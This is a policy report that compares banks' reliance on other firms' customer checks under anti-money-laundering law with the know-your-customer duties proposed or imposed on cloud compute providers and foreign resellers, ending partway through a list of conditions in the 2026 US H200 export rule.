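# Anti-money-laundering reliance on foreign customer checks as a model for compute providers

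## Customer checks in banking and in cloud computing

Anti-money-laundering law requires a bank to identify its customers before it handles their money. If another supervised firm, often in another country, has already checked a customer, the law may let the bank use that check, provided the bank still answers to its own regulator if the check proves faulty. Lawyers call this reliance. Since 2023 researchers, and then the US government, have wanted similar checks from the companies that rent out the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI). Those companies have customers and resellers all over the world, so they must decide whose checks to accept, as banks have for decades.

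### Why banks identify their customers

Money laundering means making criminal proceeds look lawful, and at some stage it usually requires an account at a financial firm. If the account is anonymous, or belongs to a company whose owners nobody can trace, an investigator who finds a suspicious payment cannot link it to a person. The law therefore requires banks to make the first checks, because they deal with customers long before the police do. In the United States, the main statute is the Bank Secrecy Act, which the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, enforces. EU law calls a firm with such duties an "obliged entity", a category that includes accountants, notaries, estate agents and casinos as well as banks.

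The formal name for the checks is customer due diligence (CDD). Most proposals for cloud computing use the everyday term, know-your-customer (KYC), for much the same thing. The international standard is Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which divides CDD into four parts:

- (a) Identity. The bank identifies the customer and verifies the identity against reliable documents or data from an independent source, such as a passport or a company register.
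- (b) Beneficial owner. The bank finds the natural person who in the end owns or controls the customer, and takes reasonable measures to verify who that person is. With a company, this means understanding the whole chain of ownership.
- (c) Purpose. The bank establishes what the customer wants the relationship for.
- (d) Ongoing monitoring. For as long as the relationship lasts, the bank compares the customer's transactions with what it knows of the customer's business and risk, and where necessary asks where the money came from.

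A company wants a bank account for importing furniture. For (a), the bank checks its registration certificate. For (b), the register shows that a foreign holding company owns it and that one woman owns the holding company. For (c), the company says it expects to pay suppliers in Vietnam about $50,000 a month. If $2 million arrives from a casino a year later and leaves the same afternoon, the bank will notice only if it has kept up the monitoring in (d).

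Banks run these checks when they take on a customer, carry out a large one-off transaction, suspect laundering, or doubt the information they already hold. A bank that cannot complete the checks must turn the customer away or end the relationship, and consider reporting the matter to the authorities.

### What FATF is, and why countries obey it

The Group of Seven set up FATF in 1989 as an intergovernmental body without a founding treaty. Under FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), member governments commit to implementing the Recommendations in full and to undergoing "mutual evaluations", which are peer reviews of a country's laws and how well they work. The mandate is not intended to create legal rights or obligations. Its list of members includes the United States and China. Nine regional bodies promote the standards and run evaluations in countries that are not FATF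 members.

FATF (2012) adopted the current forty Recommendations and last amended them in June 2026. Each country turns them into law in its own way, so a bank in Frankfurt that falls short of Recommendation 10 breaches the German or EU rule that implements it, not the Recommendation itself. Turner (2015), in *International Regulatory Convergence Through Soft Law*, credited FATF with considerable success in harmonising national systems even though it has no formal authority under international law.

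Much of the pressure comes from two public lists. The "grey list" names countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses under FATF's monitoring, and the "black list" names those that have failed to act and are not cooperating. On 30 October 2026 FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list and kept Iran, North Korea and Burma on the black list. FinCEN then told US financial institutions to consider FATF's stance when they review their own policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

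Grey-listing does not prohibit any transactions, but it costs a country money. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), by two economists at the Inter-American Development Bank, compares financial flows in the quarters around a listing with the level predicted from the country's economic conditions, and also tests for a sudden jump at the date of publication. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, and only 40 to 70 percent of the loss was recovered after a country left the list. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that large foreign banks tighten credit lines and screen payments more strictly as soon as a country is listed, and are slow to rebuild relationships afterwards.

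Earlier studies often found little or no effect. Lagarda and Verastegui say this is because annual data are too coarse to show a reaction to a single announcement, which seems plausible. The fall in inflows that they find is concentrated in emerging and developing economies, so a rich country probably has less to fear, and it is not evidence that laundering fell. For compute, the mechanism matters more than the exact size of the fall. FATF's standards have force because private banks, worried about their own regulators, pull back from countries that fail to meet them.

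### How companies rent computing power

Developers train and run the largest AI models in data centres that hold tens of thousands of specialised chips. Few developers can afford to build one, so most rent capacity from a compute provider, which may be a cloud company or a data-centre operator.

Customers usually rent computing power as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider supplies processing, storage and networks, and the customer installs whatever software it likes, including the operating system. In software as a service, by contrast, the customer uses a finished program, such as a chatbot, and the provider decides what runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) counts IaaS firms as compute providers, along with some "platform" services that leave the customer enough freedom over software. It excludes firms that only offer access to a ready-made model.

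Data-centre leasing works more like commercial property. The operator provides space, electricity and cooling for the tenant's own servers, or leases out servers that are already installed. These contracts tend to be large and long-term, so the operator may know its tenant well, but it need not know anything about the tenant's own customers.

A foreign reseller buys capacity from a compute provider and sells it to its own customers, under its own contracts and often its own brand. The reseller holds those customers' names, addresses and payment details. When the US government proposed customer checks for IaaS in 2024, the trade association i2Coalition (2024) objected that the draft definition of a US provider did not reflect who has access to customer information in practice.

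How much a provider knows about even its direct customers depends on the size of the order. Someone who opens a small account online may give little more than an email address and a payment card. A developer that wants thousands of chips has to negotiate with a sales team and reserve them in advance, and the provider will check whether the developer can pay. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suspected that providers already do something close to KYC in such cases, for commercial reasons. At the time, though, US law did not require providers to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips.

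Providers know how much computing power each customer uses, because they bill by type of chip and by the hour. They have a much harder time seeing what the customer does with the chips. Contracts usually promise confidentiality, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data.

### Why governments want to know who is renting

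The oldest reason for customer checks in cloud computing is hacking. An attacker can rent an American server for an afternoon, work from an address that looks domestic, and close the account before investigators have completed their paperwork. On 19 January 2021 President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Department of Commerce to make US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) verify and record the identity of people who apply for accounts. In March 2026 the White House still counted that order among the measures it had taken under the national emergency over malicious cyber activity.

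Export controls raised a different worry, that Chinese companies could rent the chips they were barred from buying. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but those restrictions covered shipments of hardware. Egan and Heim pointed out a year later that a Chinese company could still use the chips through the cloud, and that no formal mechanism existed to detect this. Some members of Congress wanted to ban such rentals outright. Egan and Heim opposed a ban because a provider can see how much each customer uses and cut off access at any moment, whereas a chip can't be recovered once it has left the country. They also feared that a ban would reduce American cloud companies' market share and drive China to build its own supply. Their argument depends on the provider knowing who the customer really is, since it would not know to cut off a military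 laboratory that had rented under the name of a shell company.

The remaining reason is that training a frontier AI model takes so much computing power that a list of the largest customers is also, roughly, a list of the developers whose models might prove dangerous. A government with that list would have early notice of large training runs and would know whom to ask about safety. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 acted on this idea and led to a proposed rule that would require US providers to report foreign customers who train large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

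### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Egan and Heim, who were then at the Harvard Kennedy School and the Centre for the Governance of AI, openly based their scheme on banking. Its requirements closely match the four parts of CDD. A provider would collect a customer's proof of incorporation, registered address, list of directors and tax number, and check them against government registries. It would record the name, birth date, nationality and home address of every beneficial owner. It would ask in general terms what the computing power was for and, where relevant, look into any sublessors. Afterwards it would watch for changes, such as a customer buying far more than its stated project needs, or appearing to train models after saying it would only run finished ones. The provider would report customers that matched a government high-risk profile.

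All this would apply only above a threshold, which they suggested setting at the amount of computation used to train models such as GPT-4. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, and only a handful of models would have reached the threshold in 2023. Providers would set warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold and cut off any customer that reached it without passing the checks. Smaller customers might face a lighter identity check under the 2021 order.

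Parts (a) and (b) look the easiest to carry over, since any company with a bank account has already produced the documents. Part (c) is weaker because, as Egan and Heim conceded, a provider can record what a customer claims to be doing but will often struggle to verify it. They also expected evasion similar to structuring in banking, where customers split their payments to avoid the reports that US banks must file on transactions above $10,000 in a day. An AI developer could likewise split a training project among several accounts or providers. To detect this, providers would have to share information about their customers, which antitrust law may restrict among competitors.

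Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and that banks largely ignored the rules until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston caused reporting to rise sharply.

Egan and Heim wanted an international body for compute, modelled on FATF, because a purely American scheme might push customers towards countries with laxer rules. They did not say what would replace the big banks that give FATF's lists their force. The closest equivalent in their paper is a threat by the United States to withhold chips, which is much less precise and is controlled by one government.

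Five months later Heim and colleagues generalised the idea, describing compute providers as intermediaries between the state and AI developers, comparable to airlines that check passengers' identities and refuse boarding, or to banks under anti-money-laundering rules. They gave providers four roles: securers, which protect models and data from theft; record keepers, which track who used how much computing power; verifiers, which check who customers are and some of what they do; and enforcers, which refuse service to customers who break the rules. They thought providers could probably work out whether a job was a large training run, and how much computation it used, from data they mostly hold already. Providers would need direct access to the customer's code and data to learn what data went into the training. Heim and colleagues also included firms that supply computing power to themselves,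 so that an AI company could not avoid the rules by running its own data centres.

By then the Department of Commerce (2024) had published its proposal for US providers of IaaS, with comments due by 29 April. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) likened the proposed customer identification program to the one banks have had for many years. According to another law firm, Crowell & Moring, providers would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers ran such a program. The Consumer Choice Center (2024), an advocacy group, objected to the comparison with banks. It complained that the definition of IaaS covered essentially any cloud service, and that providers would end up holding names, card numbers and telephone numbers for every potential customer, creating privacy risks. Binding US rules have since made some suppliers of chips and computing power responsible for checks on customers abroad.

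### One customer, several countries

Suppose a drug company in Seoul rents chips from an American cloud company, leases part of a data centre in Malaysia and buys extra capacity from a reseller in Germany. If all three suppliers do thorough KYC checks, each will ask for the same certificate of incorporation, trace the same shareholders and ask how the company will use the computing power. Such checks are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms spent $274.1 billion worldwide on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States.

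The opposite case is more worrying. An American provider sells a block of capacity to a reseller in Dubai, and the reseller signs up the company that will actually use it. The provider has a file on the reseller but only the reseller's word about the user, and no American official has seen how the reseller carried out its check, or whether it did. Banking regulators met both problems long ago and responded with FATF's Recommendation 17, which lets a bank rely on another firm's check under certain conditions but holds the bank responsible if the check was bad. Those conditions assume that a regulator supervises the other firm, which is generally true of foreign banks but may not be true of a reseller of computing power.

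## What reliance is, and what it is not

Recommendation 17 is a permission, and each country decides whether to grant it. Where a country does, a financial institution may use another firm's CDD for parts (a) to (c) of Recommendation 10: the customer's identity, the beneficial owner and the purpose of the relationship. Part (d), ongoing monitoring, falls outside the permission, so the relying firm has to watch the account itself. CFATF's *Recommendation 17* reproduces the full text. (CFATF is FATF's regional body for the Caribbean.)

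### The criteria of Recommendation 17

A Luxembourg bank has a new client who already has an accountant in Dublin. Two years ago the accountant checked her passport, traced the companies she owns and noted why she invests abroad. Before the bank can use the accountant's file, Recommendation 17 sets three criteria for the bank and one for the government of Luxembourg:

- The bank must immediately obtain the information that the accountant gathered under parts (a) to (c). The accountant's word that the client is genuine would not do. The bank needs her name, the owners of her companies and her reasons for investing in its own records from the start.
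- The bank must take adequate steps to satisfy itself that the accountant will supply copies of the passport and other documents on request and without delay. Until the bank asks, the copies can stay in Dublin.
- The bank must satisfy itself that the accountant is "regulated, supervised or monitored" for CDD and record-keeping, and has measures in place to comply.
- Luxembourg must take account of what it can find out about country risk when it decides in which countries the relied-upon firm may be based.

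The bank remains ultimately responsible for the CDD, even if the accountant makes a mistake. If both firms belong to the same financial group, the authorities may accept group-wide rules in place of some of these steps.

Irish law requires the accountant to check clients and keep records, but Recommendation 17 gives the accountant no duties to the bank. To be sure of seeing the passport, the bank has to get the accountant to agree to show it. FATF also restricts which firms a bank can rely on. The firm must be a financial institution or one of the other businesses and professions that FATF's standards cover, such as accountants and lawyers, and it must be supervised or monitored.

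FATF's interpretive note to the Recommendation explains what sort of arrangement the criteria are for. The relied-upon firm usually already has a relationship with the customer, independent of the one the customer is about to form with the relying firm, and it applies its own procedures. The word "usually" allows some exceptions to the existing relationship, but the firm must apply its own procedures. If the accountant had checked the client on the bank's instructions, using the bank's procedures, that would not be reliance, even though the same accountant had looked at the same passport.

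Reliance saves the bank the cost of a fresh check. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for bank regulators, treats it as one of the two usual ways for a bank to use another firm's CDD. Under the committee's guidance, in Better Regulation's *Annex 1 Using another bank, financial institution or third party* (2020), the relying bank may be exempt from applying its own measures at the beginning of the relationship. But the bank then depends on a check made for another purpose. The accountant wanted to know whether it was safe to prepare this woman's tax returns, and may not have asked what a bank would ask before wiring her money to Panama.

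### The EU version

The EU rules now in force are in Articles 25 to 29 of Directive 2015/849, which tells member states what to put in their own laws. Article 25 lets each member state choose whether to permit reliance at all (LawPlayer, *Directive (EU) 2015/849 Article 25*). Some states added their own limits. EBA (2023), a European Banking Authority answer to a question about outsourcing, quotes a passage on states that required the relied-upon firm to meet the same rules as domestic firms, or rejected an initial identification more than 24 months old. The Dublin file might therefore be too old for a bank in one member state even if a bank in another could use it.

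The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will apply directly to firms, without the need for national laws, from 10 July 2027, except for football clubs and agents, which have until 2029. International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026) still gave the July date this November. Three of the regulation's articles deal with reliance, which, according to its recitals, is meant to avoid identifying the same customer repeatedly.

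Article 48 lets one obliged entity rely on another, inside or outside the EU, for the same three parts of CDD. The relied-upon firm must apply the regulation's rules on CDD and record-keeping, or equivalent rules if it is outside the EU. Its supervision must also be consistent with the standards the EU sets for its own supervisors. The relying firm remains ultimately responsible. If it relies on a check from outside the EU, it has to weigh the geographical risk, and it cannot rely on checks from some countries unless its own branches or subsidiaries there carried them out.

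Article 49 requires the relying firm to obtain the necessary information and make sure it can get the supporting documents, all within five working days. The two firms must also set out the terms in a written agreement.

Article 50 requires the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) to issue guidelines on when reliance is acceptable, what each firm is responsible for, and how supervisors should approach reliance.

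This is stricter than FATF's text, which sets no fixed deadline and does not mention a written agreement. FATF also accepts a relied-upon firm that somebody "monitors", a looser word than the EU's. The recitals add that the relied-upon firm keeps its own duties, including the duty to report suspicious transactions.

AMLA's deadline for the reliance guidelines is 10 July 2027, the day the rules begin to apply. AMLA may well miss that deadline. Its guidelines on how firms assess the risks of their own business were due on 10 July 2026, and Abbott Pugh (2026), in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*, reported their publication on 2 December, nearly five months late. Firms already have a fairly good idea of what an EU check will contain, because AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), which specify the information to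 collect, reached their final draft on 30 September. But a bank that wants a reliance agreement ready by July 2027 will probably have to negotiate it before AMLA has explained what a good one looks like.

### Outsourcing and agency

A bank can also hire somebody to check its customers, but the interpretive note excludes this from Recommendation 17. In outsourcing, the contractor checks customers on the bank's behalf using the bank's procedures, and the bank controls how well the contractor carries them out. An agent also acts in the bank's place. For example, many mortgage brokers act on behalf of the lender, and the recitals of the European Union's regulation put the anti-money-laundering duties in such cases on the lender alone.

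EU law has also long distinguished reliance from outsourcing and agency. LawPlayer's *Directive (EU) 2015/849 Article 29* gives the current rule, which excludes outsourcing and agency from the articles on reliance where the contract makes the contractor count as part of the firm. The new regulation has no direct successor to that article, but it covers outsourcing separately in Article 18, which also treats the contractor as part of the firm that hired it.

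Outsourcing under Article 18 requires a much closer relationship than reliance does. The firm must notify its supervisor before the contractor starts, inspect the contractor's work regularly, and be able to explain to the supervisor why the contractor works as it does. It is fully liable for anything the contractor does or fails to do. It can't outsource certain decisions, including whether to accept a customer and what risk profile to give them. Unlike reliance, outsourcing can cover at least some ongoing monitoring, although the firm must approve the criteria for spotting unusual transactions.

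The European Banking Authority confirmed in 2023 that its definition of outsourcing did not include reliance. That definition came from its 2019 guidelines, and the authority published their replacement in September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). The change should matter little here, because the legislation separates reliance from outsourcing regardless of the guidelines.

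A contractor does not have to be an obliged entity and may have no anti-money-laundering supervisor, because the hiring firm's control makes up for that. Outsourcing is therefore possible where reliance is not, which could matter a good deal in an industry where nobody supervises customer checks. But outsourcing saves little of the work that reliance would, because the contractor has to follow the hiring firm's procedures for every customer, including those it has already checked under its own.

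### Correspondent banking

A small bank in Ghana has customers who need to pay in dollars, so it opens an account with a large bank in New York and sends their payments through it. This is correspondent banking, in which one bank, the correspondent, provides banking services to another, the respondent. The relationship is ongoing, and Recommendation 13 sets extra rules for it when the two banks are in different countries.

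The New York bank's customer is the Ghanaian bank. According to FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016), the New York bank must identify the Ghanaian bank and its beneficial owners, learn what kinds of customers will use the account, and look into the Ghanaian bank's reputation and the quality of its supervision, including any past investigation for money laundering. It must also assess the Ghanaian bank's controls, which in a risky case may mean interviewing the compliance officers or visiting in person. The New York bank's senior managers must approve the relationship.

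The New York bank does not have to carry out CDD on the Ghanaian bank's customers. FATF wrote the guidance partly because many banks feared they had to check their customers' customers. FATF lists confusion over the phrase "know your customer's customer" among the reasons for "de-risking", in which banks cut off whole countries or classes of customer instead of managing the risk. Two months before the guidance appeared, American regulators also told US banks that they had no general duty to check a foreign bank's customers, according to JD Supra's *Treasury and Other Agencies Issue Guidance to Banks on Correspondent Accounts*.

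The New York bank will still learn about individual customers when its monitoring system flags a payment and it asks the Ghanaian bank for an explanation. It may ask how long the customer has had an account, who owns the customer and where the money came from. FATF does not regard these questions as CDD on the customer, since they concern one suspicious payment and are usually asked after it has gone through.

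The banks have further duties if others can use the account. In a "nested" relationship, the Ghanaian bank lets other banks send payments through its New York account. The Ghanaian bank must disclose these banks to the New York bank, which must also look for any undisclosed ones. In a "payable-through" account, the Ghanaian bank's customers use the New York account directly, for instance by writing cheques. The New York bank needs a way to identify the ultimate user. It must also be satisfied that the Ghanaian bank has done sufficient CDD on everyone with direct access and will provide a customer's details on request.

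That last arrangement comes close to reliance, because the New York bank depends on somebody else's checks and can ask to see the results. But it uses them to judge whether the account is safe to run, and the people who write the cheques remain the Ghanaian bank's customers. The Luxembourg bank was using somebody else's file on its own customer. A correspondent can do that too, since FATF's guidance allows for it to rely on another bank's check of its customer, the respondent, where national law permits.

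### The same company under two contracts

Suppose a Japanese compute provider rents chips to a drug-design company registered in Singapore. When the company signed up, the provider collected its certificate of incorporation, traced its shares through a holding company to two founders, and recorded that it wanted to simulate how molecules bind to proteins. The company now needs more chips than the provider has in Japan.

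In case one, the company opens its own account with a German provider, which gives it access to chips and bills it. In case two, the company stays with the Japanese provider, which rents capacity from the German provider and resells it. The contracts differ, but in both cases the same chips may run the same program, and the file on the company is in Japan.

Case one has the form of reliance because the Singapore company is the German provider's own customer. The Japanese provider has a separate, earlier relationship with the company and checked it under Japanese procedures for its own reasons. If the German provider followed the banking rule, it would immediately get details of the company, its owners and its stated purpose from the Japanese provider, and the two providers would agree in writing on access to the documents. The German provider would then monitor the company's use of the chips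 itself, and would be responsible for the whole check if the founders turned out to be fronts for somebody else.

The German provider's use of the Japanese file has only the form of reliance, because compute providers are not obliged entities and Article 48 does not apply to either firm. Reliance is also a way of meeting a legal duty, so unless a law requires the German provider to check its customers, it can accept the Japanese file, or no file at all, as a business decision. If the Japanese provider checked mainly whether the company would pay, its file may contain little about military links, for much the same reason that the Dublin accountant's file might lack what a bank needs.

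Case two is closer to correspondent banking. The German provider's customer is now the Japanese provider, and the German provider may never have heard of the company in Singapore. Following Recommendation 13, the German provider would check who owns the Japanese provider, what sort of customers it serves, how well it vets them and whether anyone supervises it, but would not vet each of those customers itself.

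How close the parallel is depends on how the company uses the chips. If it sends its work to the Japanese provider, which runs it on the German machines, the arrangement is like an ordinary payment through a correspondent account. If the company's engineers log in to the German machines themselves, it is more like a payable-through account, and the German provider ought to be able to find out who they are. Infrastructure as a service will often work this way, since the customer controls the software. If the Japanese provider sells some of the capacity to a reseller in Jakarta that has its own customers, the relationship is nested.

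Banks have one advantage in case two that compute providers lack. International payments are supposed to carry the names of the sender and the recipient, and FATF expects correspondents to pay attention to how respondents handle payments without them. The New York bank can check these names against a sanctions list even though it has no file on the people. A rented server carries no such names, so although the German provider might notice that the Japanese provider's usage has risen tenfold in a week, it may be unable to tell whether one customer or fifty caused the rise.

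The correspondent rule would also give governments less information than many of them want. In case two, the German provider's customer list would show only the Japanese provider, even if the Japanese provider's customer were training one of the largest models. A government could order the German provider to identify end users as well. The German provider would then need the Japanese provider's file to meet its own duty, as in case one, but the duty would concern a company with which it had no contract. This is very close to the "customer's customer" duty that FATF has said it does not require of banks. It would raise the same worry about de-risking, because a cautious German provider might stop selling to foreign resellers.

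### Subsidiaries, marketplaces and identity vendors

If the Japanese provider is a subsidiary of the German one, the contracts still determine whether the arrangement is reliance. In case one, where the company has a separate account at each firm, the German parent would be relying on a member of its own group, which banking law makes easier. If the subsidiary's staff check the company for the parent, following the parent's manual, they are doing outsourced work. In case two, the parent supplies its own subsidiary, and the European Union's regulation does not apply to financial services that one member of a group provides to another. The parent would not have to investigate the subsidiary as a respondent, but it would have to make sure that the subsidiary checked the company properly.

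A compute marketplace is a website where owners of spare chips find people who want to rent them. The answer for a marketplace depends on how it works. One that buys capacity and sells it on is a reseller, as in case two. Another might only introduce the two sides, who then contract with each other. If that marketplace has checked the Singapore company for its own purposes before letting it open an account, an owner who accepts the check is doing something like case one, and Recommendation 17 expressly covers "introducing business". If the marketplace instead checks renters to each owner's specifications, it is a contractor.

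EU law offers a precedent for regulating marketplaces. Crowdfunding websites, which match people seeking money with people willing to give it, were open to laundering, and some escaped regulation. The new regulation makes these intermediaries obliged entities, which must carry out their own customer checks. A legislature could do the same with compute marketplaces. That would be sensible if the chip owners are small firms, or individuals with a few machines, who could hardly be expected to trace the shareholders of a company in Singapore.

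The identity-verification vendor is the easiest to classify. In its usual form, it is an outsourced service. Suppose the German provider pays a vendor to compare the founders' passports with photographs of their faces and to look the company up in the Singapore register. The vendor has no business of its own with the company, and it does what the German provider asks, to the standard the provider sets. It isn't enough for the German provider to describe the result as a check by an independent third party.

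Some vendors keep a verified identity on file that a person can present to many firms. This looks more like reliance, since the vendor has a relationship with the person and follows its own procedures. But the vendor does not qualify as a relied-upon firm unless the law requires it to carry out CDD and someone supervises how it does so. A bank may still be able to use the identity as evidence in its own check, as it would use an entry in a company register. EU law provides for this with approved forms of electronic identification, and AMLA's draft standards specify the features they must have.

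### The argument for copying the banking rule

The attraction of the banking rule is clearest in case one, where it would spare the German provider and the company a second round of the same checks. To show that the German provider should be allowed to use the Japanese check, as a bank might, a supporter needs four premises:

1. The useful checks can be shared. What a government wants to know about the company must be something that the Japanese provider can establish, write down and pass on. A certificate of incorporation passes this test easily. The company's later use of the chips may not.
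2. Liability keeps the relying firm careful. The German provider must stand to lose enough from a bad check to look hard at the Japanese provider's work before accepting it, and to turn it down if it is poor.
3. A regulator supervises the relied-upon firm. Somebody with the power to inspect and punish must be able to find out whether the Japanese provider really makes the checks that it describes. The German provider has no such power over a foreign company that may also be a competitor.
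4. The other country's rules are equivalent. The checks that Japan requires must achieve what the German provider's own law is after, even if the forms and procedures differ.

If all four hold, the borrowed check is about as good as a new one and costs less, so there is little reason to forbid it. All four have a basis in Recommendation 17 or the EU's version of it, though banking law mostly assumes the first, because banks were collecting identity documents long before anyone thought of sharing them.

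Banking law holds the relying bank responsible for a bad check and also requires that somebody supervise the firm that carried it out. Someone might argue that compute providers need only the first rule, because a German provider facing a large enough penalty would make the Japanese provider check carefully, perhaps by writing audits into the contract, and governments would not need to require supervision or equivalence. Requiring supervision as well still seems right for any harm that is much larger than the fine or comes to light years later, because a firm can then be liable on paper and have little reason to be careful.

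Each premise can also fail on its own. If the first is false, the German provider may obtain a perfect copy of a file that lacks the information that matters. If the second is false, it has an incentive to choose whichever foreign provider asks the fewest questions. If the third is false, the Japanese provider could invent its checks and nobody would know until something went wrong. If the fourth is false, a conscientious supervisor in Tokyo could fully enforce a rule that doesn't require anyone to check who controls the company.

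## US rules that make suppliers answer for foreign customer checks

Reliance is optional under a rule modelled on banking, so in case one the German provider could either use the Japanese file or make its own check. For compute, the US government has instead tried to make suppliers responsible for whether foreign firms know who their own customers are, through a proposal in January 2024 and two binding rules in 2026.

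### A duty to make others check

If an American cloud company sells a block of capacity to a reseller in Dubai, a duty to make others check requires the company to make sure the reseller identifies whoever uses that capacity. The duty applies whether or not it saves the company work, and it usually adds work because the company has to write the requirement into its contract, review the reseller's procedures and decide what to do if they are poor.

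This duty differs from reliance in what happens when the other firm has checked nobody. A bank that finds the Dublin accountant's file empty can carry out the CDD itself and open the account. The American company can't solve the problem by checking a customer itself, because its duty concerns how the reseller treats all of the reseller's customers. The company has to either make the reseller start checking or stop supplying the reseller.

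A law could both require the American company to identify end users and let it use the reseller's file to do so. But the requirement alone does not give the company permission to use that file.

The duty is more like correspondent banking, where a New York bank must examine a Ghanaian bank's controls. But Ghanaian law requires the Ghanaian bank to carry out customer due diligence regardless of what the New York bank asks for. A reseller in Dubai may have no such obligation under local law, in which case only its contract with the American company requires it to check customers.

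### The proposal of January 2024

The 2024 proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs US export controls, was written to carry out the 2021 order on hackers and the 2023 order on AI. The 2023 order also extended the identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), explains that hackers could rent through a reseller that kept no record of identities, and investigators would then struggle to get a name even with a legal demand.

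The direct checks would apply to any US person that offers infrastructure as a service, including American resellers. Commenters had argued that "United States person" should not cover an American company's foreign subsidiaries. On that reading, a Dublin subsidiary that resells its parent's capacity would presumably count as a foreign reseller, and the parent would have to make the subsidiary check its customers.

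Providers told Commerce that they collected no uniform set of data before opening an account. The 2021 order required Commerce to specify the documents and procedures for verifying a foreign customer, and the records to keep. A provider can hardly tell which customers are foreign without asking every customer for some information, so American customers would probably have to provide it too.

The proposal defines a foreign reseller as any foreign person who uses an account with a US provider to supply IaaS products, "in whole or in part", to somebody else. A consultancy in Lagos that rents servers for its own work and lets two clients use the spare ones would seem to qualify. The provider would have to require each reseller to verify the identity of foreign persons who open or keep accounts with that reseller. "Foreign" here means not American, so the Dubai reseller would probably have to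 verify almost all its customers.

This is not reliance, because the people being checked are the reseller's customers and the provider does not use the reseller's file to complete a check of its own. The reseller also would not be free to follow its own procedures, as a relied-upon firm does under Recommendation 17, because Commerce would set the minimum standard and the provider would impose it. In that respect the reseller is more like a contractor, except that it keeps the customers and the profit.

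Reliance would become useful if one of the reseller's customers opened a direct account with the American provider, because the provider would then have to verify someone on whom the reseller already had a file. American banks, whose customer identification programs were the obvious model, may use one another's checks in such cases under certain conditions. The 2021 order, by contrast, requires providers to limit other parties' access to the information they collect, except where access is lawful and consistent with the order. That exception could permit reliance, but it does not set up a system for it.

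The proposal would require more reporting when a foreign customer trained a large AI model with capabilities that could help in cyberattacks. A provider would have to bar a reseller from offering its service unless the reseller reported every foreign customer that used it for such training. The provider would pass each report to Commerce, including at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Commerce would thus learn the name of an end user that had no contract with any American company, which it would not learn under the correspondent rule.

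#### Exemptions and restrictions on whole countries

A provider could apply to exempt itself, a type of account or one of its foreign resellers from the identity checks. It would send the Secretary of Commerce a written description of how it deters abuse of its service, and the Secretary would decide whether that met security best practice. A reseller with good systems for spotting hackers might therefore not have to identify its customers. Banking law has nothing comparable, since a bank with excellent monitoring under part (d) of CDD must still identify its customers under part (a). The exemption makes some sense if the only worry is hacking, because an attack can show up in what a server does. It makes much less sense if the government wants to know whether a Chinese military laboratory is renting chips, since the laboratory's training run may look like anyone else's.

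Some commenters opposed any exemptions because they thought exemptions went against the purpose of the order. Others hoped that following published best practices would spare them the cost of compliance.

The Secretary would also gain the power to prohibit or restrict accounts for people in an entire country. The Secretary would first have to investigate, consult other agencies, and have reasonable grounds to conclude that a significant number of people there either resell American cloud services that hackers use or rent the services themselves to hack. A second power would target individual foreign persons with a pattern of such conduct. The test for a country is how much abuse comes from it, whatever its laws on customer identification.

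#### What commenters said

Commerce had asked for comments on the 2021 order in September of that year, and its proposal summarised the 21 it received. Commenters generally supported verifying prospective customers' identities, although some thought this would be useless against hackers because they could get round the checks. Most expected substantial costs. Several wanted a risk-based approach, in which a provider looks harder at riskier customers, and the proposal takes account of a provider's size, complexity and risk.

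Commenters on the power to restrict accounts warned that foreign customers might move to providers from other countries. That objection also has some force against the reseller duty. The proposal places duties on American providers rather than on the chips they use, so the Dubai reseller could avoid them all by buying its capacity from a French company.

The i2Coalition's objection about access to customer information also applies here. An American provider can demand that a reseller check its customers, but the provider has no records of its own to compare the results with.

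President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the explicit instruction for the reseller checks and the training reports. The 2021 order remains in force, including its instruction to propose checks on direct foreign customers. It also mentions sub-lessees, which might give Commerce some basis for covering a reseller's customers. The binding rules of 2026, however, rest on export-control law and are built around controls on chips.

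### Chips for China, January 2026

Until January 2026, the US government presumed that it should refuse licences to export the H200, an older Nvidia AI chip, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance, provided they go directly from the United States to China or Macau. Several of its conditions concern people with whom the exporter has no direct contact.

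The operator is the "ultimate consignee", the party that finally receives the goods. If it rents the chips out, its customers are "remote end users". The exporter must do the following to qualify for the review:

- confirm that no military or military-intelligence user, and no party on certain US restriction lists, will get remote access to the chips;
- obtain from the operator a description of its KYC procedures for keeping such users out, and give the description to the bureau;
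- supply a list of the intended remote end users that are in, or have a parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela;
- verify that an operator offering IaaS keeps the forbidden users out, does not let them use algorithms trained on the chips remotely, and does not pass the weights of models trained on them (the numbers that make up a trained model) to undisclosed users without permission.

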